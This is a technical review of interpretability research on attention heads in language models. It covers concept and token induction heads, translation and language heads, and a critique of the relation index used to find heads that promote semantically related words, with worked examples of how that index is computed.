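| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
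|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense strings | Accuracy collapses | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops quickly |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Changing to capital letters | Little change | Little change |

Removing concept heads harms translation but not nonsense copying, and removing token heads has the opposite effect. Either column alone would be weak evidence, because one task might be more fragile and get worse whenever the model loses any useful heads, but fragility can't explain both results. The model can still copy English words after either removal because it can copy them token by token or as whole words.

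The results give accuracy as a share of the intact model's accuracy, so they don't show that Llama-2-7b is poor at synonyms even when intact. It has less accuracy to lose on synonyms than on translation, which makes the drop in synonym accuracy less informative.

The split between the two kinds of head is less clean in other models. Llama-3-8b seems to use both for capitalization. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damages nonsense copying, probably because the two groups overlap more. Pythia-6.9b is the main exception, since removing its token heads also damages translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in Pythia because it trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. This is only a guess, as Pythia also differs from the other models in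 other ways.

The researchers chose concept heads for their effect on multi-token words, so the split between concept and token heads might only reflect word length. They repeated part of the experiment on Llama-2-7b, testing one-, two- and three-token words separately with 256 prompts per task. The split was clearest for two- and three-token words. It was weaker for single-token words, and removing concept heads did less damage to the translation of single-token French words. Token heads may therefore help translate single-token words, where next-token copying could work if the head's output is loose enough.

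The lists also make it easy to find the right word. When the model has to fill in item 10, the earlier list contains the same number followed by the word to translate, so a head can find the word by matching the number exactly, without recognising that a French word resembles an English one. The damage to translation is good evidence that concept heads supply the word's meaning, but it isn't evidence that they match "chat" with "cat", as Olsson and colleagues' translation head appears to do.

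### Paraphrasing instead of copying

If the token heads handle exact wording and the concept heads handle meaning, a model without its token heads should still reproduce the gist of a text. Feucht and colleagues removed the top 32 token heads from Llama-2-7b and gave it two copies of a literary sentence to continue. The intact model would repeat the sentence, but the altered model wrote a recognisable paraphrase that dropped "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times".

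When given a short Python loop that collects every other item of a list, Llama-3-8b wrote a one-line version that does the same thing. The other three models also failed to reproduce the code exactly, but their versions weren't equivalent to the original.

Similarly, when given a list of English words, Llama-2-7b stopped copying and wrote sentences that used the words in order. The second word on the list was "visage", and the second sentence was about a "face".

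The researchers compare this with deep dyslexia, a condition that can follow a stroke, in which people understand written words but may read "canary" aloud as "parrot". Psychologists use such cases to argue that people read by two routes, one for whole words and one that sounds out the letters. The paper's title refers to this theory.

These are selected examples, and removing 32 heads showed the effect best without stopping the copying. Pythia-6.9b did much worse. With 32 heads removed, it added claims that weren't in the literary sentence, such as that it agreed with the comments. It came close to an exact copy only when the researchers removed 16 heads and also gave it more of the beginning. On the word list, neither Pythia-6.9b nor OLMo-2-7b reproduced any words. The paraphrases support the two-route account well for the Llama models but only weakly for the other two.

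### Swapping outputs between prompts

Removing a head shows that the model needs it, but not what information it carries. To find out, Feucht and colleagues used activation patching, adapting a method from *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024).

That earlier work patched a model's whole internal vector at the last position of a translation prompt. For example, one prompt might translate "book" from German to Italian and another "lemon" from French to Chinese. When the vector from an early layer of the German-Italian prompt is inserted into the French-Chinese one, the model still gives the Chinese word for "lemon". With a vector from a middle layer, it gives the Italian word for "lemon", and with one from a later layer, the Italian word for "book". The vector therefore acquires the output language before the concept, so a swap at the middle layers can change the language without changing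 the concept.

*Separating Tongue from Thought* averaged the vectors for one concept across several languages and found that the model translated better from the average than from a single language's vector. If each language represented the concept in its own unrelated way, averaging should have blurred it.

To test whether the concept heads deliver this shared content, Feucht and colleagues swapped only the outputs of those heads. Each prompt showed five word pairs and then a new word to translate. They recorded the heads' outputs at the end of a Spanish-Italian prompt, for example one ending in "niño" ("child"), and inserted them at the end of a Japanese-Chinese prompt about a different word. They repeated the swap for each of the ten tokens the model generated.

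When the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt were swapped into a prompt that called for Chinese, Llama-2-7b tended to produce the Chinese word for "child", which was the meaning of the Spanish word. If the heads had carried the finished Italian word, the answer should have been Italian, so the output language must have come from a part of the model that the swap didn't change. The effect peaked at about 80 heads, or 8% of the model's 1,024. Removing that number of concept heads also best separated translation from nonsense copying, which suggests that both experiments identify much the same group.

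An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected word or any of several listed synonyms, or if it was only a fragment of one of them. Lenient scoring alone wouldn't make the answers move from one word's meaning to another's, but it could inflate the size of the effect.

The weights of the concept heads also seem to extract meaning. Feucht and colleagues combined the OV circuits of the top concept heads into one matrix, applied it to the model's vector at "inals" in "cardinals", and converted the result into tokens with the unembedding. The top tokens were about sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the surrounding sentence. Heads that copied only the spelling would not be expected to produce this difference.

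### What sets the output language

To translate a word, a model needs both the word's meaning and a signal for which task to perform. Given "messy", it might have to produce a French translation, a synonym or the antonym "neat", and the meaning of "messy" is the same in each case. Function vector heads are the obvious candidates for providing this signal, because their outputs indicate which task the examples in a prompt call for.

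When Feucht and colleagues swapped function vector heads from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one, Llama-2-7b translated the German word into English instead of Russian. Swapping concept heads has the reverse effect, changing the concept but keeping the output language. Removing function vector heads also badly damaged translation, as we'd expect if the model needs both the word's meaning and the task.

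Concept copying heads and function vector heads are not completely separate. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score is also the strongest function vector head by a wide margin, and the two scores have a weak positive correlation in all four models. Whether the language swap works also depends on the languages. Moving function vector heads from the Spanish-Italian prompt into the Japanese-Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian. The swap worked when the new language was English, possibly because English is easy to trigger in a model trained mostly on English.

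In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in whole sentences. They built prompts with five example translations, then changed the examples to either correct translations in a mixture of the wrong languages or sentences in the right language that didn't match the originals. For each head, they replaced its output on the altered prompt with its average output on good prompts and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token recovered. They called the heads that aided recovery on the wrong-language prompts language heads, and those that aided recovery on the mismatched prompts translation heads.

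In Google's Gemma-3-12B, 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1% of the total, stood out for each kind of damage. The top 5% of each group had a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all heads in either group) of 0.13, so the groups are mostly separate. When Lasnier and colleagues added the average outputs of about 1% of each group to a prompt with no instructions or examples, the model translated about as well as it did with explicit instructions. Adding the outputs from only one group gave poor results.

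When Gemma translated from English into another language, removing 1% of the language heads made it switch between several languages within a sentence. When it translated into English, it kept writing English whichever group of heads was removed, but the translations got worse, especially without the translation heads. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the continued English output to English being the model's default. That would also explain why Feucht and colleagues could switch Llama-2-7b into English but not into Italian.

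Lasnier's translation heads and Feucht's concept heads play different roles. Lasnier and colleagues averaged each head's output over many sentences, which removes the content of any one sentence and leaves something closer to an instruction to preserve the meaning. They swapped these averages between 20 translation directions with little loss, except for some languages with little training data, such as Wolof. This shows that the model uses much the same signal for translating whatever the languages, but not that it represents the meaning of a particular sentence in a shared form.

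Lasnier and colleagues also found none of the heads that earlier work had identified as aligning each generated token with its source token, though they made this comparison in only one model. They attribute the result to the different aim of their search. The alignment heads sound much closer to the 2022 translation head, and the earlier work showed by ablation that they matter for translation. So there is causal evidence that some heads align words across languages, but those heads may not be the ones that supply the meaning or set the language.

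The heads that matter for translation also matter within a single language. For each target language, *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) ranked heads by how much they favoured the correct translation, summed over seven language pairs, and removed the top ten. In tests with 400 examples per language, performance fell on translation, multiple-choice questions and judgments of whether a sentence is acceptable. This agrees with Feucht and colleagues' finding that concept heads serve synonyms and antonyms as well as translation. However, such broad damage is harder to interpret than their results on vocabulary lists, where each removal left some tasks intact.

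### Is the copied meaning neutral between languages?

Feucht and colleagues describe the copied meanings as independent of language. The swaps partly support this, because the same head outputs can lead to an Italian word in one prompt and a Chinese word in another. But the shared form could still favour some languages over others.

The swap and averaging experiments cannot distinguish a language-neutral code from one built around English. Suppose the model represented "niño" as something very close to the English word "child", and later layers translated that into whatever language the prompt called for. The swap would still work, because those layers would translate the code for "child" into Chinese for the Japanese-Chinese prompt. Averaging would also work, because the vectors for "Buch", "libro" and "book" would all be close to the code for "book", and so would their average.

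Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that their models were trained mainly on English and that the representations are probably biased towards it. They also cite Schut and others, who argue that representations of concepts are biased towards English in some tasks. The models' default to English output is weaker evidence of this bias, because the choice of output language seems to depend on different heads from the ones that carry the meaning.

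A failed swap would also be ambiguous. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) averages a concept over several source languages and inserts it into a prompt with a different output language. According to the paper, this succeeds only if the concept's representation is shared across languages and the model can produce the output language from that shared form. If a swap into Wolof failed, the concept might still be shared across languages, and the model might just be bad at writing Wolof.

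A better test would use words from other languages that English merges into one. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, while English can use "blue" for both. If a head's output went through something close to the English word, a swap from Russian into another language with separate words for the two should often lose the distinction. The existing experiments can't detect this loss because they count any listed synonym as correct.

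## How is a head that promotes related words detected?

The copying score can't detect semantic induction heads because it measures how much a head promotes the word it attends to. A head that attends to "pen" and promotes "writing" scores close to zero. Ren and colleagues' relation index is calculated in mostly the same way, but it measures how much a head promotes a related target token while attending to the source token.

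Ren and colleagues applied the method to InternLM2-1.8B, an open model with 24 layers of 16 heads (384 in total). The text came from AGENDA, a dataset whose test set has 1,000 paragraphs, each with a knowledge graph of the relations it describes. Every relation is a triplet of source token, relation and target token. For grammatical relations, the program spaCy parses each sentence, and the source is the word that governs the other, so "nice pen" gives (pen, modifier, nice). A knowledge relation looks like (pen, Used-for, writing). The names in AGENDA's graphs are often several tokens long, so they replaced each name with a single capital letter so the same formula would apply.

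### Which positions count

Suppose the model is at position j, the source token is at position s, and a(j, k) is the attention that the head gives from j to an earlier position k. The head gets a score for this triplet at this position only if the source has the highest attention and

a(j, s) / (largest a(j, k) for k ≠ s) > 2.2

Ren and colleagues count a case only if the ratio of the source's attention to the runner-up's is high enough. If the source gets 50% of the attention and the runner-up gets 20%, the ratio is 2.5 and the case counts. At 40% and 20%, the ratio is 2 and they skip the case.

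The method uses a threshold because a head's output mixes contributions from every position it attends to. If two words get similar attention, a rise in the target's logit could come from either. Ren and colleagues chose 2.2 from the data. Among cases where the source already had the highest attention, under 5% had a ratio above 2.2. They repeated the analysis of grammatical relations with thresholds of 2.0 and 2.5, and much the same heads stood out. This is reassuring, but the range is narrow, and they later dropped the ratio when they followed the heads through training.

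Ren and colleagues say that in the cases that pass, the head attends "exclusively" to the source token, which is too strong. If the source gets 11% of the attention and the runner-up gets 5%, the ratio is 2.2, but the other 84% can be spread thinly over the rest of a long sentence.

The threshold can also exclude cases that it should keep. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, "I have a nice pen for writing. The pen is", the head should attend to "pen" and promote "nice". But "pen" appears twice, so a head that attends equally to both occurrences has a ratio of 1 and fails the test, even though all of its attention is on the right word. This probably matters less in the grammatical analysis, which takes one sentence at a time.

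### From the head's output to a score

For the cases that remain, Ren and colleagues compute the following:

p = softmax( x(j) · W_OV · W_U )

q(t) = max( 0, p(t) − m )

relation index = q(target) / Σ over t of q(t)

W_U is the unembedding matrix, so the first line turns what the head writes into a number for every token in the vocabulary. In the other two lines, t ranges only over the distinct tokens that have appeared so far, and m is the mean of p over those tokens. The x(j) in the first line is suspect because it is the current token's vector, and a head's output normally comes from the tokens it attends to. The remaining steps are the same whichever vector is used.

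As a made-up example, take the text "A pen for writing needs" and the triplet (pen, Used-for, writing). The model is at "needs", and the head attends mostly to "pen". Suppose the projection gives the five tokens these probabilities, with a mean of 0.04:

| Token | Probability | Minus the mean | After zeroing negatives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| pen | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
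| for | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| writing | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| needs | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The relation index is 0.06 / 0.07, or 0.86. The index excludes the other 0.80 of the probability, which belongs to tokens that aren't in the text. If the head had mainly raised the probability of "ink", a sensible next word that is also related to "pen", that increase would not have counted.

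This restriction to tokens already in the text comes from the copying score, where it makes sense because a copied token must already be there. It also helps when measuring relations, because the source token is one of the tokens compared. A head that simply copies "pen" mostly promotes "pen" and scores low for "writing". However, the index can only detect a relation when both of its words have already appeared.

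Finally, Ren and colleagues average the index over the positions and triplets that count for a head. They apparently set no minimum number of cases, which makes some averages hard to interpret. In the published results for the relation "is a kind of", the colour scale runs up to 1.0. A head can average 1.0 only if the target was the only token above the mean in every case. Such a head could be very specialised, but it seems more likely that it passed the attention test only once or twice.

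The counting also seems to have changed. In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, the formula doesn't require the target to have appeared by position j. If it hasn't, its excess is included in the numerator but not the denominator, so the ratio can exceed 1. The later version scores only positions where both words have appeared, and it counts a repeated token once. The top scores for subjects and objects fell from about 0.4 in the first version to about 0.3 in the later one. Either change could have contributed to the drop.

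### A share, not a strength

Ren and colleagues list three limitations of their work: it covers only English, relations between two tokens or entities, and models with about a billion parameters. The other problems described in the rest of this section are inferences from the published formulas, with no experimental support beyond the evidence cited.

The index measures the target's share of the credit, which can be high even when the head barely affects the prediction. Suppose the head in the example above writes the same vector at a smaller and smaller size. All of the probabilities approach 1/92,544, since the vocabulary has 92,544 tokens. The differences between them shrink together, so the target's share of those differences falls from 0.86 but levels off at about 0.69. A head whose output is too small to change any prediction could therefore still have one of the highest scores in the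 model.

A stronger output raises the index. Doubling the size of the vector doubles every logit and squares the ratios between probabilities, so "writing" goes from twice as probable as "needs" to four times as probable. The mean now lies just above "needs", so only "writing" exceeds it, and the index rises to 1.

| Size of the head's output | Relation index |
|---|---|
| Close to zero | 0.69 |
| As in the example | 0.86 |
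| Doubled | 1.00 |

The softmax makes the score depend on the size of the head's output, but not in a way that tracks the head's importance. The original copying score had no softmax. Olsson and colleagues subtracted the mean from the logits themselves, and a score computed that way wouldn't change with the size of the output. Neither version measures how much the head matters, so a researcher would want to report the raw rise in the target's logit next to the index.

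Transformers also usually rescale the residual stream just before the unembedding, which changes the size of every head's contribution. The printed formula omits this step. Given the table above, including it could change the scores, and not necessarily by the same amount for each head.

"Raised" is relative here too. A token counts as raised if its probability is above the mean for tokens in the text, even if the head has pushed all of those tokens below the average for the whole vocabulary. Suppose a head lowers the probability of every word in the text, but lowers "writing" slightly less than the others. "Writing" then gets an index of 1 even though the head makes it less likely.

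This method does not detect heads that suppress related words. If a head attends to "pen" and specifically suppresses "writing", the zeroing step gives it a score of 0, the same as a head that ignores the relation. Such heads plausibly exist, since Olsson and colleagues found heads with negative copying scores in their larger models. They would also encode the relation, in the sense that their output depends on it.

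Chance scores depend on the length of the text. The shares of all the distinct tokens add up to 1, so with n distinct tokens, a target picked at random gets 1/n on average, which is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.025 for 40. A relation whose words tend to come early in a sentence will therefore have a higher chance score than one whose words come late. Ren and colleagues' control uses the tenth token as the target of every triplet. It gives scores below 0.1 but doesn't match the real targets for position. Picking a random target from the same text at each position would be a fairer comparison.

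### Which token's vector belongs in the formula?

The first line of the calculation applies the OV circuit to x(j), the vector at the current position. But a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, as in Ren and colleagues' own general formula, so a head at "needs" that attends to "pen" writes something derived from "pen". The expression x(j) · W_OV equals the head's output only if the head puts all of its attention on "needs". Taken literally, the index selects positions where the head attends to the source token and then measures an output that doesn't depend on that token.

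The printed formula is the same in every version, from the first to the one that appeared at the ACL conference in August 2024. The surrounding text is ambiguous about whether the formula should use the source's vector. Ren and colleagues say that they measure how much a head raises the target "when attending to" the source, which only makes sense if the source's vector is involved. But they also describe the OV circuit as computing a head's output "at the current token regardless of the attention pattern", which is close to what the printed formula does.

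Ren and colleagues modeled their calculation on the copying score in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), a study of OPT-66B, an open model with 4,608 attention heads. Its pseudocode adds a softmax to the original copying score and uses 100 random sequences of 100 to 892 tokens. From the softmax on, the calculation is almost the same as for the relation index, except that it uses the most-attended token instead of the target. The input vector is the head's actual output, because Bansal and colleagues define it as the attention weights multiplied by the values of the attended tokens. If Ren and colleagues adapted this procedure in their code, they used the right vectors, and x(j) · W_OV is careless notation for the head's output at position j.

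There are other signs that Ren and colleagues' formulas are shorthand. The printed formula for the attention test leaves out the division by √d that appears in their general formula, which would raise every attention ratio to the power √d. With d = 128, the head width in a similar model they trained themselves, a ratio of 1.07 would become 2.2. They found that under 5% of the ratios exceed 2.2, so the top two tokens would nearly always have almost equal attention. That is hard to believe, so they very likely used the model's real attention weights. They also define x as the raw embeddings of the tokens, although only heads in the first layer receive input close to that. Bansal and colleagues' pseudocode also has a gap, since it passes a head's 128 numbers straight to an unembedding that needs 9,216.

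x(j) is probably a slip of notation, but the high scores can't confirm this, because the literal formula could produce high scores too. The printed condition counts every position j ≥ max(s, o), where o is the position of the target. This includes the target's own position, although the text says that only tokens after both words count. In "We present a model", for example, "present" is the source and its object, "model", is the target. At "model", a head might well attend back to the verb. The literal formula would then apply the OV circuit to "model", and any head that copies would raise "model". It would score 1 for the object relation without using the verb.

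Even if x(j) is a slip, there are two ways to correct it, and they measure different things. One uses only the source's vector, and the other uses the head's full output, as Bansal and colleagues do. The difference is clear for a head that only copies, meaning it raises each token's logit in proportion to the attention the token gets.

| Vector before the unembedding | What it represents | Score of a pure copying head |
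|---|---|---|
| x(j) · W_OV, as printed | What the head would write if it attended only to the current token | 0, or 1 if the current token is the target |
| x(s) · W_OV | What it would write if it attended only to the source | 0 |
| Σ a(j, k) · x(k) · W_OV | What it does write | Up to about 0.3 |

The 0.3 in the last row is there because the target may also get some attention. Suppose a text has 20 distinct tokens, and the head gives 45% of its attention to the source, 20% to the target, and spreads the rest evenly. The average share is 0.05, so if the head's output is small, the excesses are proportional to 0.45 − 0.05 for the source and 0.20 − 0.05 for the target. The index is then 0.15 / 0.55, or 0.27, even though the head does not encode the relation. The threshold of 2.2 limits this effect. The target can get at most 1/2.2 of the source's attention, so the index of such a head stays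 below 1/3.2, or 0.31.

That ceiling is close to the best scores for the grammatical relations, which are about 0.3. A copying head would average that much only if the target were a close second in its output nearly every time, which is unlikely. Copying therefore probably doesn't explain the top scores on its own, though it could add to them. The source-only version avoids this problem and is better for measuring what a head writes when it attends to "pen", but the full output is a better measure of the head's actual contribution to the prediction.

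Ren and colleagues' paper links to the public model and dataset but not to code for the index. Anyone could still compute all three versions of the index and see whether the same heads stand out. The paper's scores are usable but provisional until someone does this.

### What later layers do to a head's output

All three versions apply the unembedding directly to the head's output, so they leave out whatever later layers do with it. If we ignore the final rescaling, the effect of a head on the target's logit is

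total effect = out · w + Σ over later blocks b of (change in the output of b) · w

Here out is the head's output, w is the unembedding column for the target token, and the change in a block's output is the difference between running the model with the head and without it. Direct projection gives only the first term. The second term includes only the following feed-forward block for a head in the last layer, but almost the whole model for a head near the start.

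The relation index could miss semantic induction heads that act through later layers. Suppose a head in an early layer attends to "pen" and adds a vector to the residual stream that means something like "the topic is writing tools". That vector needn't resemble the unembedding of "writing". A feed-forward block several layers later could respond to it by raising the logits of "writing", "ink" and "paper". Removing the head would lower all three, but its relation index would be close to zero.

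Feucht and colleagues' concept induction heads affect a word's second token only through later heads, so direct projection at the current position would not have detected that effect.

Direct projection could also make unimportant heads look important. An early head's output may happen to point towards "writing" while later layers use it for something else or cancel it. Ren and colleagues report that a head in layer 2 is among those that most often have the highest index for the grammatical relations. More than 20 layers follow it, so its direct projection is a weak guide to its effect on the final prediction.

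Olsson and colleagues' copying score, which uses the same kind of projection, agreed well with a measure of copying computed from the head's OV matrix in small models without feed-forward blocks. But in those models the induction heads form in the last layer, so no later layer can change their output. In their models with 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads form in the first half of the network. The check was therefore done where direct projection, which ignores processing by later layers, leaves out the least.

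A fuller measure already exists in the paper that Ren and colleagues took their formula from. Besides the copying score, Bansal and colleagues computed an importance score for each head:

importance = average of | out · (gradient of the loss with respect to out) |

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the head's output changes, including effects through all the later layers. Multiplying it by the output estimates how much the loss would change if the output were zero. For relations, one could use the target's logit instead of the loss and drop the absolute value, so that heads that promote the target and heads that suppress it get opposite signs. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the output, so it is less accurate for large changes.

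Bansal and colleagues used the gradient because removing each of 4,608 heads in turn, on 14 tasks, would have taken too much computation. InternLM2-1.8B has only 384 heads, so a researcher could remove each one, run the rest of the model, and record how far the target's logit falls at the positions where the head attends to the source. As usual with this method, another head may compensate for the missing one, but the test would still distinguish heads whose output points towards a related word from heads that make the model more likely to predict it.

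## Which relations were found, and do the heads recall them or read them from the text?

Ren and colleagues found heads with high relation indexes for all ten relations they tested, three from grammar and seven from knowledge graphs. They write that these heads "recall" the target token, which suggests that the heads retrieve something the model learned in training. The experiment on knowledge relations can't show that, because the researchers replaced every named thing in the text with a single letter. The model has no stored facts about what "B" is for, though it may know what a pen is for. Other researchers, using prompts that don't contain the answer, have found heads that do retrieve facts from the weights.

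### Grammatical relations

Ren and colleagues scored all 384 heads of InternLM2-1.8B on sentences from AGENDA's test paragraphs, which are abstracts of research papers. As a control, they scored the same heads with the tenth token of the text in place of the real target.

| Relation | Source token | Target token | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Verb | Its subject | Close to 0.3 |
| Object | Verb | Its object | Close to 0.3 |
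| Modifier | Noun or verb | The word that modifies it | Somewhat lower |
| Control | Any of the above | Tenth token | Below 0.1 |

About ten heads have distinctly high scores for objects, while high scores for subjects are spread over more heads. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model stores the object relation in a few heads and the subject relation in many.

They also suggest that the model learned modifiers less well, noting that a 20-layer model they trained themselves was less accurate on modifiers when judging whether two words stood in a given relation. However, this is only weak evidence about InternLM2-1.8B, which is a different model.

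Before scoring the heads, the researchers checked whether the model's attention reflects grammar. They trained a small classifier on 200 sequences of under 32 tokens to find the word that governs each token from the model's attention weights and the word embeddings. On 100 new sequences, it found the right word for 52% of tokens.

The 52% result is far better than a blind guess, which would be right about 3% of the time in a 30-token sentence. But the governing word is often next to the word it governs, so a guess based on word order would also beat chance. The embeddings could help too, since a classifier can learn from them that adjectives usually depend on nouns, without looking at attention. Even if all of the 52% came from attention, it would show where the heads attend, while the relation index measures what they write.

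### What the tenth-token control leaves open

The gap between 0.3 and 0.1 is too large to be luck. Among 384 heads, a few will score well by chance, but none reached 0.1 in the control, which covered the same heads. The heads clearly favour the real targets over the arbitrarily chosen tenth token. But the real targets differ from that token in several ways besides their relation to the source, and those differences could explain the preference.

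Subjects and modifiers often come just before the source token, so a head could promote them because of their position alone. In "nice pen", a previous-token head copies information about "nice" into the vector at "pen", as in the basic induction circuit. A later head that attends to "pen" and copies this information will promote "nice". It would do the same for a preceding word that has no grammatical link to "pen".

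A head could score well on objects by responding only to word class. Objects are usually nouns, while the tenth token may be a comma or a fragment of a word. If a head promotes nouns whenever it attends to a verb, each noun in a four-noun sentence gets a quarter of the credit. The head then scores 0.25 for objects, close to the best scores in the table, without distinguishing the object from the other nouns.

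Many sentences in research abstracts begin with "We propose" or "We present". A head that promotes "We" whenever it attends to a verb would get a very high subject score on these sentences. The frequency of "We" might also explain why so many heads have high subject scores.

A better control would keep each source and current position but replace the target with an unrelated word from the same sentence. The replacement should be in the same word class, about as common, and at a similar distance from the source on the same side. The useful measure is then the difference between a head's scores for the real target and the replacement.

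Short sentences won't always contain a suitable replacement, so a researcher could also write pairs of sentences with the same words in different roles, such as "The doctor near the lawyer waved" and "The lawyer near the doctor waved". When it attends to "waved", a head that encodes the subject relation should promote "doctor" after the first sentence and "lawyer" after the second. A head that promotes the nearest noun would do the opposite, and a head that promotes common words would favour the same noun both times.

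### Knowledge relations between letters

The seven knowledge relations in AGENDA are Part-of, Compare, Used-for, Feature-of, Hyponym-of ("is a kind of"), Evaluate-for and Conjunction. The index scores one token at a time, so Ren and colleagues used capital letters in place of the names of the things these relations connect. They left out A, I, N, S, W and E, which often appear alone with a meaning of their own, and kept the other 20.

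They also removed the most frequent function words, such as articles and prepositions, to reduce noise. This may have removed some of the evidence for the relations. Suppose one abstract mentions "a parser for Japanese" and another mentions "Japanese and Korean". After letters replace the terms, these become "B for C" and "B and C". If "for" and "and" are among the words removed, both become "B C", and a head can no longer distinguish Used-for from Conjunction unless the surrounding words indicate the relation.

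Each relation had between 5 and 15 high-scoring heads, and Ren and colleagues describe the patterns as clearer than those for grammar. Used-for, Hyponym-of and Conjunction were the most concentrated in particular heads. The researchers then swapped source and target and found that some heads scored high in both directions, which they take as a sign that the model understands the relations as reciprocal.

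They don't rule out a simpler explanation. Capital letters look very different from the ordinary words around them, so a head could attend to one letter and promote the other letters in the text without using any relation. With four letters in the text, the three it isn't attending to would each get a third of the credit, for a score of 0.33. With only two letters, the score would be 1. Such a head would also score equally well in both directions. If the letters appear in alphabetical order, a head that continues the alphabet would score even higher, because it would promote the next letter mentioned.

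Ren and colleagues report the tenth-token control only for grammar. It wouldn't help much with the knowledge relations, because the tenth token would usually be an ordinary word. The right comparison is with another letter from the same text that is unrelated to the source. Without that comparison, the knowledge results are weaker evidence than the grammar results, even though the knowledge patterns look cleaner.

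### Heads shared between relations

Whether two words are related depends on the text, while copying works the same way in any text, so Ren and colleagues reasoned that different texts might use different heads for the same relation. They found the head with the highest relation index for each triplet and counted how often each head ranked first. Again, about 5 to 15 heads did so frequently for each relation.

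Some heads ranked first for several relations, and head 4 in layer 2 ranked first for the grammatical ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that one head can serve several human-defined relations and that several heads can serve the same relation.

Head 4 may instead encode something broader that subjects, objects and modifiers share, such as being close to the source. This seems at least as likely for a head in layer 2, which receives vectors that have passed through at most two earlier layers.

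Some heads in other models also serve more than one function. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) sorts heads into four categories: knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms such as copying. Of the heads that could be classified, 38% in GPT-2 XL fell into more than one category, compared with 20% in two Pythia models and 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. The share generally fell as models grew, although Llama 3.1 8B had the same 11% as the 70B model. Ren and colleagues studied InternLM2-1.8B, which is about the size of GPT-2 XL, so some of the sharing they saw may be due to the model's small size.

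### What a source token can contain

A head that attends to "pen" can promote "writing" because its OV weights link the two words regardless of the text, which is recall. Alternatively, earlier layers may have copied "writing" from elsewhere in the text into the vector at "pen", where the head reads it. Ren and colleagues' index gives the same score in both cases.

Word order limits the second case, because the vector at a position can't contain a word that comes later in the text. Ren and colleagues don't discuss this limit.

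| Relation | Usual order in English | Could the source's vector contain the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Subject, then verb | Yes |
| Object | Verb, then object | No |
| Modifier | Adjective, then noun | Usually |

The heads scored about as high on objects as on subjects, and higher than on modifiers. They should have scored lowest on objects if they read the target from the source's vector. If the verb appeared again after the object, its vector there could contain the object, but this must be rare because the grammar analysis takes one sentence at a time.

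There are two more plausible explanations. One is that the heads also attend to the object itself and copy it. A pure copying head can score up to about 0.3 this way if the index uses the head's full output. The other is that the heads have learned which objects often go with particular verbs. A head whose weights link "solve" with "problem" would promote "problem" after attending to "solve", and "problem" would count if it also appeared in the sentence. This would be a kind of recall, but of common word pairs instead of facts. If any of Ren and colleagues' heads recall their targets, they probably do so in the grammar experiment, where the real words are still in the text.

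Permanent links of this kind can't help with letters, because the same letter stands for different things in different texts. A head that attends to "B" in "B improves D" can't read "D" from that position, because "D" comes later, and nothing in its weights favors "D" over "F". It could promote "D" if the text mentioned "B" again, since earlier layers could have added "D" to the second "B". Ren and colleagues' example, "I have a nice pen for writing. The pen is", repeats "pen" in this way.

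This makes the heads that score high in both directions harder to explain. If "B" and "D" each appear once, the source comes before the target in one of the two directions, and in that direction the head can't be reading the target from the source. A head that promotes any nearby letter, or attends to both letters, would not have this problem.

The argument assumes that the index uses what the head reads from the source. If Ren and colleagues' code instead used the current token's vector, as their printed formula does, word order would not be an obstacle, because the current token comes after both words.

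### Heads that recall facts from the weights

Researchers can study recall with prompts that don't contain the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", completed with "Apple". The relation index would miss this kind of recall because it covers only tokens already in the text.

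They found that the models recalled facts in three steps:

1. Early feed-forward blocks add facts about the subject to the vector at its last token. At "Music", this vector comes to contain many words connected with Beats Music. Geva and colleagues compared the 50 highest-scoring tokens in such vectors with Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, and close to half of them matched. When they switched off the early feed-forward blocks, this share fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention blocks.
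2. The final position collects information about the relation, here "is owned by".
3. Attention heads at the final position attend to the subject and extract the fact that fits the relation.

To test the third step, they blocked the final position from attending to the subject in a range of middle and upper layers, which lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention block had the final answer as its top token for 68% of prompts. In those cases, the answer had ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads did more than copy the most prominent word there.

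Some of this knowledge is in the heads' weights. Geva and colleagues multiplied each head's OV matrix by the token embeddings on both sides, which gives a score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. In 30% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, at least one head's weights linked a token of the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links came from 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers. The other extractions may depend on information that the feed-forward blocks add, which this test would miss because it uses only the raw embeddings.

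How much attention and feed-forward layers each contribute to factual recall varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward blocks to recall at the subject's last token. Heads also differ in what they attend to. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) studied prompts about which sport a person plays and found that some heads attend to the person, some to the relation, and some to both. The heads that attend to the person can extract facts unrelated to the question. A head can therefore promote a word linked to the token it attends to even when the text doesn't call for that link.

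Elhelo and Geva extended the weight-based test to 20 relations in six models. They computed the following matrix for each head:

M = E · W_OV · W_U

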